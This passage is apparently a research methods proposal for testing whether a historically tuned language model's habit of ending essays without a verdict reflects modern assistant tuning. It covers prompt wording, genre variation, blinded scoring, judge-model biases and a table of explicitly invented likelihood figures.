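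Including complete sample essays in the prompt would be a mistake, because models copy the habits of the samples. With four short newspaper passages in its prompt, the largest Polish model in *Wieszcz-XIX* used a spelling that later became standard in only 3% of the relevant words, down from 27%. Four sample essays that ended in verdicts might change how a model ends its own essays just as much.

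Askew's headings and the debating societies' notices could supply several hundred questions in period wording. The researcher should mark in advance which are about facts and which are about what people ought to do, and also which are still disputed today. It would help to ask some in both directions, such as whether the law should keep the death penalty and whether it should abolish it. Every model that Triedman and Shmatikov tested in full favoured the "pro" side of disputed questions, in one case 78.8% of the time. If a verdict depends on how the question is worded, it still counts as a verdict but provides little evidence of a settled opinion.

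All versions must receive identical wording. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues replaced a phrase such as "undocumented migrants" with "illegal immigrants", open-weight models switched sides in 16.9% of matched pairs.

**Varying the genre.** *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) used requests for help with writing, for information and for an opinion. Prompts made from a template gave different estimates of a model's stance from more natural prompts written by an AI model, most clearly when the prompts were meant to be neutral. A historical version of the test could ask for an essay, a letter to a newspaper, a sermon, an encyclopaedia entry and a plain opinion, each worded in several ways. Encyclopaedia entries may end without a verdict however the model was tuned, so the researcher should compare the model's versions within each genre.

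**Leaving the ending free.** Prompts should not tell the model to choose a side or give it "neutral" as an option. The length limit should be generous, and the researcher should record whether the model stopped by itself or reached the limit.

Scorers should receive the models' answers in random order and without the models' names, mixed with real period texts that the researcher sampled without regard to how they end. The period texts provide the missing estimate of how often people at the time left such questions open.

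Scoring each answer alone is better than comparing answers in pairs. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, found that post-training made two families of small judge models more sensitive to story length and presentation order. Researchers who use judge models should check that the models' labels do not simply follow length. Blinding will not be perfect, because an experienced reader may recognise a model by its style.

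The researcher should decide beforehand which results would count against the test. The claim that open endings indicate modern tuning would fail if the period-tuned version, or the period texts, left questions open as often as the modern-tuned version. With about 470 independent answers in each group, the margin of error on the difference would be about five percentage points. Finding no difference would rule out a gap as large as that between 15% and 22.1%, whereas the same finding with only 47 answers in each group would rule out very little.

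If both tuned versions left more questions open than the base model by the same amount, the cause would be tuning in general. The claim that verdicts indicate no modern tuning would fail if the modern-tuned version gave at least as many verdicts as the period-tuned one. That would be plausible if the modern-tuned version's example answers came from an assistant as willing to commit as GPT-5.5.

### Adding other signs

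The test might work better if scorers also recorded whether the answer replies to objections. Whately and Wesley would lead us to expect replies from period writers, while an assistant can list both sides and leave every point unanswered. Invented figures for 100 balanced answers of each kind show how the two signs could combine:

| | Without modern tuning | With modern tuning | Likelihood ratio |
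|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to objections, verdict | 70 | 30 | 0.43 |
| Reply to objections, open ending | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| No reply, verdict | 15 | 30 | 2 |
| No reply, open ending | 5 | 30 | 6 |

An open ending alone has a ratio of 2.7 (40/15), and a missing reply alone has a ratio of 3 (60/20). Multiplying them gives 8, but the true ratio for an answer with both signs is 6. The product is too high because writers who answer objections also tend to give verdicts, so the two signs are partly the same evidence. In this example, an open ending that follows a reply to the objections is no evidence.

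Scorers may find replies harder to identify than verdicts. *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays* gives an invented example of a reply that admits armies could misuse cloning, then argues that shared moral values make this unlikely. In the student essays from the online forum, kappa for such attacking relations was 0.737, lower than for the main claim. Labellers often missed objections packed into an "although" clause. They also had little practice, because only 140 of the 1,130 arguments in these essays contained an attack. In *A School Student Essay Corpus* (2024), alpha was only 0.58 for whether one part of an essay supported or attacked another.

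The reason an answer gives for ending without a verdict may be more useful. Scorers could record whether the answer appeals to the evidence, the reader's judgment or differing values, or gives no reason. Finding enough cases is difficult. If 3.1% of a base model's answers end open, collecting 30 open endings takes about 970 balanced answers.

It takes less work to build a baseline of the reasons period writers gave for leaving a question open, because one can deliberately collect real texts that do so. Texts chosen this way can't be used to estimate how often writers left questions open. They should come from ordinary magazines, newspapers and handbooks, since Hume and Huxley probably explained their doubts more carefully than most writers.
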